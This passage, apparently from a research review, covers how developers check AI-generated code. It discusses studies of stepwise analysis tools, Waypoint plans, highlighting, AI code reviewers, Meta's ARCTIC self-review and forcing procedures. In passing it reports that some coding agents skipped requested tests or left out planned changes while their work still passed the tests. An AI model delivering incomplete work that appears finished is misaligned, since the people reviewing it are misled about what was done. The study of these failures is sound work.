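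In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) compared three systems built on GPT-4 Turbo. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each system. One was an ordinary chat tool that tried to solve the whole task at once. The stepwise system presented one step at a time, with assumptions that the user could edit before seeing the code. The phasewise system first showed its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code.

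The researchers had altered the data so that the AI always made mistakes, and told participants that it was their job to find and correct them. Participants said that both new systems made checking easier and gave them more control than the chat tool. Yet in 31 of the 108 attempts, they declared a task finished while it still contained a fault. The researchers then had to give them hints:

| System | Hints needed | Tasks not completed |
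|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 1 |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 |

Users of the stepwise system needed the fewest hints, so it may have helped them find more faults, but the difference in hints was not significant (p = 0.606) and could easily have arisen by chance in a study of this size. There were too few uncompleted tasks to compare. People could also check less if checking feels easier. One participant felt less need to validate the final result after inspecting each step.

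All three systems let users inspect intermediate variables, so the experiment tested the effect of dividing the task into steps, not the benefit of seeing values. All participants used this feature, but it was less useful when the code calculated the final answer in one go or overwrote earlier tables. Some participants asked the AI to add intermediate results so that they had something to check. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also found that people felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise system than with the chat tool.

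### Evidence from coding agents

An agent can run tests itself and present the results as evidence. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that has a coding agent write a plan containing checks for the finished work. Where possible, each check includes a command to run and its expected result. After carrying out the plan, the agent records evidence for each check, such as the command's output.

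Sixteen developers used Waypoint to review a plan for one feature of a bookmark manager, and the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. With Waypoint, they made 20 requests about tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. They also corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. But reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18 minutes instead of 8, including the time the agent spent on revisions.

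Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes (3.9 versus 3.4 on a five-point scale), but their scores on a short quiz about the plan and the codebase did not differ significantly. Better plans could justify the greater willingness, but it is not evidence that developers understood the plans better.

The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans, but the developers never inspected the resulting code or the recorded evidence, so the study can't show whether such records help people catch faults. In the Waypoint runs, the agents marked as complete all 161 checks they could perform themselves and left 49 for a person to judge.

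All 32 implementations passed the tests that Felder and colleagues wrote for the two features. One implementation from the ordinary planning mode passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes, because the tests mainly covered the database and server. A record of passing tests is more useful if it also lists what nobody tested.

### Which example exposes the version fault

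For the version function, the same displays can either expose the fault or hide it, depending on the input.

| What the developer sees | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The function returns "1.9" for "1.2" and "1.9" | Reassures wrongly |
| The function returns "1.9" for "1.9" and "1.10" | Exposes the fault if the developer knows that 1.10 is newer |
| A proposed test expects "1.10" from "1.9" and "1.10" | Exposes the fault once the test runs |
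| A proposed test expects "1.9" from "1.9" and "1.10" | Reassures wrongly if the developer approves it |
| Python sorts three versions as "1.10", "1.2", "1.9" | Probably exposes the fault, because 1.10 looks out of place |

Live values add little here because `max(versions)` does everything in one step, so the developer would see the list and the answer but not the character-by-character comparison that causes the error. Sorting the list creates an intermediate result that is easier to judge, as when participants in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study asked for extra tables. Gu and colleagues used a similar fault in their tutorial, where the AI looked for the youngest age group by sorting the ranges as text, which puts "11-15" before "6-10".

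Developers don't have to think of the right pair themselves if they write a property-based test, which states a general rule and checks it on many generated inputs. One rule for this function is that, of two versions starting with "1.", the one with the larger second number is newer. About 7% of all pairs from 1.0 to 1.99 expose the fault, so a test that tried 100 random pairs would almost certainly include at least one and could show it to the developer as an example.

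The rule still has to come from the requirement. A developer might instead write that the result must be at least as large as every other item in the list, and check this with Python's own comparison. The test would then compare the versions as text, just as the faulty function does, so the function would pass on every input and running more examples wouldn't expose the fault.

### When running the code is difficult

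Automatically showing what code does makes checking faster, so more checks are worth doing. The benefit is smaller when the code is slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Ferdowsi and colleagues chose self-contained tasks partly because live programming works poorly on complex programs and needs small example inputs. TiCoder has to run every test on every candidate program, which would be impractical if each run took an hour or changed a customer's account.

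A test can also be hard to judge. Most programmers can say which of two version numbers is newer, but few could confirm the expected output of a tax calculation or a weather simulation without considerable work. If they approve the output because it looks reasonable, they are judging the test by its plausibility instead of judging the code that way.

Developers can sometimes replace the difficult parts with simulated ones, such as a payment service that never charges anyone. The displayed values then depend on the simulation as well as the code. If an agent wrote both and wrongly assumed that the real service takes prices in pounds rather than pence, the simulated payment would succeed and the screen would show the values the developer expected.

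## Does pointing at suspicious code improve checking?

Some tools highlight the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, explain the code, or write review comments for a person to follow up. People usually act on the problems these tools point to, but they may not find more problems overall. In a controlled experiment, professional developers typically found half of the planted problems whether or not they started from an AI review. Flagging a real problem can save effort, but people may assume that any code the tool didn't flag is fine.

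### Highlighting improbable code and code people would edit

A language model calculates a probability for each token it writes, so a code editor can highlight the tokens with the lowest probabilities. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. To identify those, they had six people correct each AI-written program, then highlighted every token that at least four of them had changed.

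Thirty employees of a technology company then corrected three short, faulty Python programs written by Codex. They had no highlights for one program and a different kind of highlight for each of the other two. For each program, they had a set of tests and up to ten minutes. The two methods highlighted about the same amount of code.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens people would edit |
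|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (out of 7) | Not applicable | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit on any measure. With the other highlights, people worked significantly faster than with improbable tokens highlighted (p = 0.003), but only marginally faster than with no highlights (p = 0.066). They also added significantly less code than with no highlights. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly (p = 0.145), so the experiment shows that well-placed highlights can save effort, but not that they make the final code more correct.

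The two methods differ because an improbable token can be correct. A variable can have many reasonable names, so the model may assign each of them a low probability. A common mistake can be highly probable. In the version example, a model might be unsure whether to call the function `newest` or `latest` but confident about `max(versions)`, so highlights would draw attention to the harmless name instead of the fault. In one of the experiment's tasks, the improbable tokens included correct uses of `class`, `if` and `return`, but the only token that people usually edited was an unwanted "0".

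*Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites evidence that improbable code tokens are wrong more often than probable ones. This is compatible with the experiment. For example, if 6% of improbable tokens and 2% of the others were wrong, a highlighted token would be three times as likely to be wrong as any other, but 94% of the highlights would still be false alarms.

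The more useful highlights relied on corrections that people had already made to the same programs, but a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) describes one attempt to do this by estimating how likely each line and token is to need changing. Participants also complained that a highlight didn't tell them what to do. *HiLDe* (2025) describes an editor that addresses this by showing alternatives for uncertain tokens and explaining how they differ.

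The experiment gives little sign that highlights drew attention away from other code. When the more useful method highlighted code, people edited about 13% of the tokens it left unhighlighted. People who saw no highlights edited 21% of all tokens, but that figure includes the tokens that most needed editing. Without those, the published averages imply that this group also edited about 13%.

In one task, people may have relied too much on the highlight. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass every supplied test, but it still failed on an unusual input they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with that highlight submitted this version, as did five of the 21 others. The three submitted it sooner on average than the five, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight, but there were too few people to tell.

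### Explaining what the code does

Yan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested Ivie, an editor that automatically places short AI-written explanations next to newly generated code. It explains each important expression when the code is a single line, and summarises each block in the margin when the code is longer. Thirty-two programmers, nearly all of them graduate students, did one image-processing task with Ivie and another with a chatbot that could explain selected code. Both tools used GPT-3.5.

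Afterwards, the programmers correctly answered 90.2% of questions about the code they had written with Ivie, compared with 65.0% for the code from the chatbot task. They also found Ivie less demanding and less distracting. They spent less time looking at the generated code with Ivie (3.4 minutes versus 4.1), but the difference was not significant.

This is good evidence that short explanations in the right place help people understand unfamiliar code. But the questions were about what a function and its settings did, and the researchers had chosen tasks for which the tool gave coherent explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether Ivie helps people reject wrong code or notice a wrong explanation. For the version function, the explanation "returns the largest string" might lead a developer to think about how Python orders text, while "returns the newest version" would repeat the mistake.

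Explanations can also make people rely more on AI advice, whether or not it is right. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect, and *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that even incorrect explanations can produce it. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also describes research in which easily understood explanations reduced overreliance. The difference may be whether the explanation makes a wrong answer easier to recognise or only gives people a reason to trust it. Most of this research used multiple-choice decisions, which are simpler than judging a program.

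There is less evidence from code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI solutions with or without AI-written comments. The comments affected how closely people's submitted code matched the AI's, regardless of their expertise. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment with 34 people, found that fuller explanations increased trust in an AI reviewer, but people who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its recommendations. Neither experiment measured whether the comments or explanations helped people reject wrong code.

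Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, addresses this question more directly. An assertion is a statement in the code about what should be true when the code runs, such as the one-line test for the version function. Eighty-six Python programmers accurately judged 74% of correct AI-written assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

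If every inaccurate judgement was a wrong acceptance or rejection, these programmers accepted 51% of incorrect assertions and 74% of correct ones, a ratio of 0.69. Their approval was therefore only slightly better evidence of correctness than the hypothetical glance in the first section, which had a ratio of 0.74.

### Starting from an AI review

An AI reviewer describes the suspected problem, whereas a highlight only marks where it might be. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience did 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted 48 problems across the 12 programs. Most made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly.

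Some reviews started from scratch, others from comments by GPT-4, and a third group from comments that described every planted problem. The researchers had written this last set themselves but presented it as automatically generated. Developers could keep, change or delete the comments they were given and add their own.

| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
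| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Problems kept from the supplied review (average) | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers reported few of the rest. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. The differences in time were not significant, even with a complete review, probably because developers had to check each comment. Their confidence hardly changed.

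Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased developers towards the places it mentioned. Some of the figures support this. With the GPT-4 review, developers added about 4.7 problems of their own (11.8 minus 7.1), compared with 7.7 when they started without a review, and their comments covered fewer different lines.

Both results could also have occurred if developers searched the rest of the code as carefully as before. They had no need to add a problem they would have found themselves if GPT-4 had already reported it, and several people who keep the same GPT-4 comments will inevitably comment on the same lines. The planted problems don't settle the question. If GPT-4 and the developers had missed problems independently, together they should have found about 71%. But if GPT-4 found only problems that developers would have found anyway, the total would have stayed at 50% even with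 no change in how carefully they searched the rest of the code.

The experiment also had too few reviews, 24 in each group, to rule out a sizeable effect. Under the researchers' statistical model, the results are compatible with the GPT-4 review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted problem.

An earlier reviewer's comments can also alert people to bugs they might otherwise overlook. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without such comments. The comments helped people find specific kinds of bug.

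### Checking the AI's suggestions takes time

AI review tools can also propose fixes, which human reviewers then have to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta, begun in 2024, that writes a patch in response to a human reviewer's comment. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they were checking them. In a second trial, Meta showed the patches to the code's authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the delay disappeared.

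Meta treated the longer reviews as a problem to fix. The extra time may have been wasted, since the author still had to decide whether to use each patch. But if reviewers were catching bad patches, hiding the patches from them removed a useful check. The trials measured time but not faults, so we can't tell which happened.

Pull requests at the appliance maker Beko also took longer to close after the company introduced an AI reviewer, according to *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024). The average time rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, although the trend varied between projects. Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change.

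How often developers act on review comments is a proxy for whether the comments improve checking, and it varies widely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied about 54,700 comments by AI agents and found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that short comments with code snippets were also more likely to lead to changes. Such comments may be right more often because they are specific, or developers may accept them because applying them takes one click.

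Too many wrong comments can make checking worse. A developer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described getting so many false alarms that people started ignoring the feedback and missed real issues. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of surveyed developers often worried that relying too much on AI made reviews shallower. Of the severe problems developers reported, this was the only one they had not found a way to deal with.

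### What AI reviewers miss

AI reviewers catch some kinds of fault much more reliably than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests with one planted bug per function. Claude caught textbook mistakes, such as an error in the leap-year rule, every time, but its detection rate for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. The fault in `interpolate_rate`, a financial-sounding function, was in the method of interpolation. All five reviews declared the function correct and commented instead on whether the data was sorted, so a developer following these reviews would have checked the wrong thing.

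People and AI reviewers also raise different issues. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had, although about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. Three AI reviewers together found only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People noticed more often than the AI reviewers did that something was missing or untrue. These files are mostly prose, so the figure may not apply to code.

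*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a larger test on code, in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches for Django at three effort settings. Every patch had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong, most of them identified by the strengthened tests described earlier. The models could read the project and run their own tests. They still accepted many of the wrong patches, from 45% for Opus, the largest model, at high effort to 78% for Haiku, the smallest, at low effort. They rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct patches.

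The actual false acceptance rates may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the test they failed may check something the original request didn't require, so accepting some of them may have been correct.

Opus at medium effort accepted 47% of wrong patches and rejected 6% of correct ones. If about 17% of incoming patches are wrong, as Shen and colleagues calculate for Django, then about 65% of the patches Opus rejects will be wrong, and about 9% of those it accepts. A rejection is therefore a good reason for a person to look closely, while an acceptance only roughly halves the risk that a patch is wrong. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would treat the two verdicts this differently.

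### How Meta's ARCTIC directs attention

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a newer Meta system that compares what a developer wanted with what a coding agent did. It works in four steps:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the developer's conversation with the agent, the change's title and any linked documents. It does not see the code.
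2. Another model sees only the code changes and lists what they do.
3. A third compares the list with the inferred purpose and gives a "drift" score from 0 to 100. The score rises if the change leaves part of the request undone or adds something risky that nobody asked for.
4. A component called Spotlight looks for the regions that most need human attention. One pass proposes regions, a second discards weak candidates, and Spotlight shows the rest in order of severity.

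If drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for someone else to review it.

The first step seems to work well, since engineers approved 101 of the 112 inferred purposes they rated. The drift score is less precise. On 118 changes that people had also scored, it differed from their scores by an average of 10.3 points. It correctly classified most changes that matched the request or departed from it completely, but only 36% of those with "significant" drift.

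Faulty code can also get a low score if it appears to do what the developer asked. For the version function, the inferred purpose would be to find the newest version, and a model could easily describe `max(versions)` as doing that. The two descriptions would match, so the score would be low despite the fault.

Maddila and colleagues tested whether seeing the drift score affects what authors do. They compared earlier and later versions of 193 code changes that started with a score above 25. Scores fell by 11.8 points on average. The drop was 5.76 points larger for the 94 changes whose authors saw the score than for the 99 whose authors did not.

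This is weak evidence that showing the score helps. Authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed it, so those who saw it may have been more careful or had easier changes to correct. The p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit. The two-sided value is about 0.05, and a rank-based test gave 0.063. The researchers also measured the outcome with the same score that authors had seen, and did not check whether the later versions contained fewer faults.

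### Whether self-review is safe

Meta attributed no defects to changes that their own authors had reviewed with ARCTIC. Maddila and colleagues don't say how many such changes there were, so it's hard to know how reassuring this is. If there were 300, for example, zero defects would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. They also give no defect rate for ordinary changes to compare this with.

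The revert rates do allow a comparison. Meta reverted 0.33% of self-reviewed changes and 0.17% of standard ones. Maddila and colleagues call the higher rate acceptable for an early system. Again, its meaning depends on the missing number:

- With 300 self-reviewed changes, 0.33% is a single revert. At the standard rate, there would be at least one about 40% of the time.
- With 3,000 changes, it is ten reverts. At the standard rate, there would be ten or more only about 4% of the time.

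Self-reviewed changes should have had a lower revert rate than standard ones, because only changes that passed ARCTIC's checks could skip the wait for review. Their rate was instead twice as high, which is more worrying than it would be for a random selection of changes. It also casts some doubt on the claim of zero defects. People revert changes for other reasons, such as a change of plan, but some of these reverts may have removed faults that nobody recorded as defects.

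Spotlight's results are another reason for caution. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a problem. It identified only 9.7% of those problems, though this was about three times as many as Meta's earlier AI reviewer. Part of the shortfall may be due to the test, which gave Spotlight no credit for real problems the reviewers had missed.

How often Spotlight finds nothing matters more for the self-review rule. It raised no concern about 42% of the changes with known problems. That figure and the published result for all 298 test changes together imply that it also raised none about 62% of the 90 clean ones. An empty Spotlight panel is therefore 0.67 times as likely for a change with a known problem as for a clean one, which makes it about as weak a sign of clean code as the approval of Kaufman's programmers. A low drift score adds some evidence,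 but the researchers do not report how often the two checks together miss a problem.

### When a pointer is worth following

Marking suspicious code helps overall if reviewers find more extra faults in the marked code than they miss by checking the rest less carefully. Suppose a reviewer finds 50% of faults unaided and 90% of those a tool marks. The table shows what share of the unmarked faults the reviewer must still find to catch as many faults in total as they would without the tool.

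| Share of faults the tool marks | Share of other faults the reviewer must still find |
|---|---|
| 10% | 46% |
| 42% | 21% |
| 70% | None |

If a tool marks about 10% of faults, as Spotlight did, a small drop in attention to the unmarked code cancels the benefit. If it marks 42%, the average for GPT-4's reviews in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers can miss many more of the unmarked faults before the benefit disappears. The calculation assumes that the marked faults are no easier to find than the rest. If reviewers would have found most of them anyway, the tool helps less, and a smaller drop in attention cancels the benefit.

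The order in which people see code also affects whether they find its bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. Ranking code by suspicion could therefore help people find bugs if the ranking is accurate, but a poor ranking would focus their attention on the wrong code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before seeing the AI's. That way, the AI's comments can't influence where they look first but can still help them find problems they missed. This takes more time, and the researchers did not test it. Developers who know an AI review is coming might also put less effort into their own.

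## Do friction, checklists and review rules improve checking?

Making people stop and think before accepting AI output can reduce overreliance, but the clearest experiment was about food rather than code. Novice programmers who had to explain AI code before using it were much better at repairing it later, though nobody measured whether they rejected more wrong code. Seeing an AI tool fail seems to make people more careful only briefly. Most of the rules that teams recommend, such as self-review and limits on the size of a change, are based on developers' opinions rather than counts of faults caught.

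### Making people think before they accept

Tufano and colleagues' advice to finish a review before looking at the AI's is an example of cognitive forcing, which means changing a procedure so that people have to think where they would otherwise take a shortcut. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and having to consider an alternative diagnosis first as examples.

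Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the forcing designs, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for its advice, or had to click a button to see it. Other designs showed the advice straight away or gave none.

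| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice straight away | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the AI (p = 0.003), with no significant difference among the three forcing designs. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

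Forcing also barely changed how often people were right overall. Because the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, a rough estimate from the averages is that, when the AI was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice straight away. Forcing may therefore have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

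People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and slightly less interest in using them, but neither difference was significant. The evidence that people dislike what helps them is mostly correlational. People who rated a system higher for trust and preference did worse when its advice was wrong. This could be because forcing takes effort, which makes it unpopular, or because people who already distrust a system check it more. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

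A developer could commit to an answer by writing down the expected result before running the code. As with any test, this helps only if the chosen input would expose the fault.

Waiting seems less likely to carry over to coding agents. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer during the 30-second wait. Coding agents already make developers wait, often for much longer, and some of the developers Park and colleagues observed used that time for other work.

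### Requiring an explanation

In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested a stricter kind of forcing with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing university courses, using a framework new to them. One group worked without AI, another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third used the same model but had to explain its code before the editor would accept it.

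GPT-4o graded each explanation from 1 to 5. A score of 3 required the participant to explain how the parts of the code worked together and why. If the score was below 3, the editor kept the code out and showed questions to help the participant try again. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average.

The researcher then removed access to AI and introduced a bug into each participant's application. Courses appeared to be added but vanished when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

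| Measure | No AI | AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on tests of the application | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who fixed the later bug | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Requiring explanations added about 16 minutes to the building time, but participants still finished sooner than those without AI. The improvement in repairs is large, but the editor had asked for an explanation of how the code handled "state updates", and the bug was in that same mechanism. The benefit might be smaller for a bug elsewhere. Participants who gave explanations had also spent longer with the code, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself may have helped.

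The experiment measured whether people could repair code they had accepted, not whether they rejected wrong code. Applications built with required explanations scored no better on the tests than those built with unrestricted AI. This is some evidence that requiring explanations does not greatly improve decisions about which code to accept, although the scores were high enough to leave little room for improvement.

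People can also learn to satisfy a forcing procedure without thinking. Of the explanations that GPT-4o rejected, 62% just repeated the prompt or the names in the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that adding a forcing procedure without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave less time to think about the most serious cases. An automatic grader can reject an empty explanation, but developers at work could ask an AI tool to write a better one.

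*Do Not Copy/Paste* (2026) describes a milder obstacle that uses Unicode characters to make AI code harder to copy straight into a program. In a small pilot, people who faced this obstacle reported copying less, editing more and understanding the code better than those who didn't. They also needed more attempts to submit a working solution. The extra attempts may have come from careful revision or from editing mistakes, so they don't show that people caught more faults.

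### How people use AI affects their ability to check it

Checking code requires skill in reading and debugging it, which some ways of using AI may weaken. Sankaranarayanan describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance did 17% worse on conceptual understanding, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster. If this also happens at work, developers could become less able to check AI code even if they remain just as willing to.

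Asking the AI to explain its work may protect against this. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the six people with unrestricted AI who fixed the bug had asked for an average of 4.2 explanations while building the application, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked more questions may simply have been more knowledgeable or more interested.

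Experience with AI tools doesn't seem to substitute for programming skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty Python. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the faults that the supplied tests missed, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise.

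### Warnings and experience of failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also provide evidence on whether seeing an agent fail makes people check more carefully afterwards. Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one faulty program that failed the supplied tests, and one that passed them despite a "silent" fault. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent.

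Everyone had been warned that the supplied tests covered only basic functions, but they still handed in 43 of the 71 programs with silent faults unrepaired (61%). In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Without an unwarned group, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped, but it was clearly not enough. Tang and colleagues' participants repaired more bugs when they knew that Copilot had written the code, but their task was already to look for faults.

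After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had performed. The share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Feedback on missed faults may have caused the improvement, but so may practice, because every participant received feedback before the second round. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so they had not got better at knowing when they might have missed something.

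Seeing a visible failure had no clear overall effect on how often people fixed silent faults. They fixed 39% when the silent-fault task came before the visible failure in a round, and 40% when it came after. This comparison is less informative because everyone had already seen a failure in the first round before starting the second.

People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between (p = 0.046). This suggests that a failure makes people alert for only a few minutes, but the lower figure comes from six people. The published counts also add up to one fewer repair than the overall repair rate of 40% implies.

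If the effect fades this quickly, an occasional training session in which an AI tool fails is unlikely to keep developers careful for months. That would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Regular feedback on faults that a developer has missed seems more promising, but most teams can't provide it because they don't trace faults back to the review where the developer missed them.

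### Checklists and the order of reading

People often miss faults even when they check. Dissanayake and colleagues report that some participants ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it. A reminder to test the code wouldn't help someone who is already testing it on the wrong inputs.

This is a reason to prefer specific checklists. A reviewer can honestly tick "I have tested unusual cases" after running the version function on "1.2" and "1.9", but not an item that asks for two versions whose order changes when the computer compares them as text. Someone has to know about the fault to write such an item, so specific checklists are most useful for mistakes a team has seen before. Once a team can describe a mistake that precisely, an automated test is usually better because it can run without anyone having to remember it.

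The evidence Buçinca and colleagues cite for checklists comes from medicine. They report that interventions at the moment of diagnosis improve accuracy more than teaching doctors about common errors in advance. Developers, like doctors, have to question answers that seem right, but developers can often run a test immediately. A checklist for developers is therefore probably more useful if it prompts a test than if it only prompts more thought.

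Changing the order in which people read files takes almost no effort. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they looked at first. The experiment used human-written code, but people probably also tire or lose interest when reading an agent's changes, which can cover many files. Two reviewers could start at opposite ends of the file list, so that the same files don't get the least attention from both.

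### Agreeing a plan before the agent acts

A developer can also check an agent's plan before it writes any code. In the survey by Latif and colleagues, people who broke tasks into parts or planned their prompts were less likely to say they accepted answers because the answers sounded confident (correlations of −0.40 and −0.36). These are self-reports, and people who plan may be more careful in general.

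Developers don't always read plans carefully either. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" after repeated requests for confirmation.

Waypoint is designed to direct developers' limited attention to the parts of a plan that matter most. The agent has to list its assumptions and label each one as based on the code, an outside source, a check it will run later or nothing. It also lists important decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and hides details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a condition that the finished work must meet. The agent starts work only after the developer accepts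 the whole plan.

The developer doesn't have to confirm each assumption separately, because Felder and colleagues feared that this would lead to more automatic approval. But a developer who doesn't object to an assumption may not have read it. For the version function, Waypoint would help if the agent listed "comparing versions as text gives the right order" as an assumption. The agent might leave it out if it hadn't identified it as one.

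As described earlier, developers asked for more tests and corrections with Waypoint, but each plan took about 10 minutes longer to review and revise. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requests included in Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary planning mode. Six of the seven requests they didn't follow in the ordinary mode were for tests, a final check or delivery in stages. The two sets contained different requests, so this comparison doesn't show that Waypoint made agents more likely to follow requests.

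There is also no sign that the extra planning made the code more correct. The 32 planned implementations passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan. The tasks may have been too easy, or the tests too weak, to reveal a difference. With Waypoint, the agents did write more tests of their own, an average of 7.6 compared with 3.3, and took about 7 minutes longer to implement the plan.

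A plan can make checking worse. Felder and colleagues cite research in which plausible plans led people to trust an agent too much, and other research in which agents given poor plans did worse than agents with none. Developers may also read the finished code less carefully after approving a plan, as some participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did. Time spent on the plan then replaces some of the checking that could have found where the code departed from it.

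### Rules for teams

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a team's expertise and how it organises review determine whether coding agents make its software better or worse. If they are right, good review rules could matter more than the choice of agent. But their theory and most of the evidence for particular rules are based on practitioners' opinions.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports the largest survey, of 2,590 developers at one multinational company. About 640 of them said which changes to code review their teams had tried and which two had helped most.

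| Rule or practice | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the purpose of the change and their decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Say how the change was made, including any use of AI | 18% | 10% |
| Provide review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

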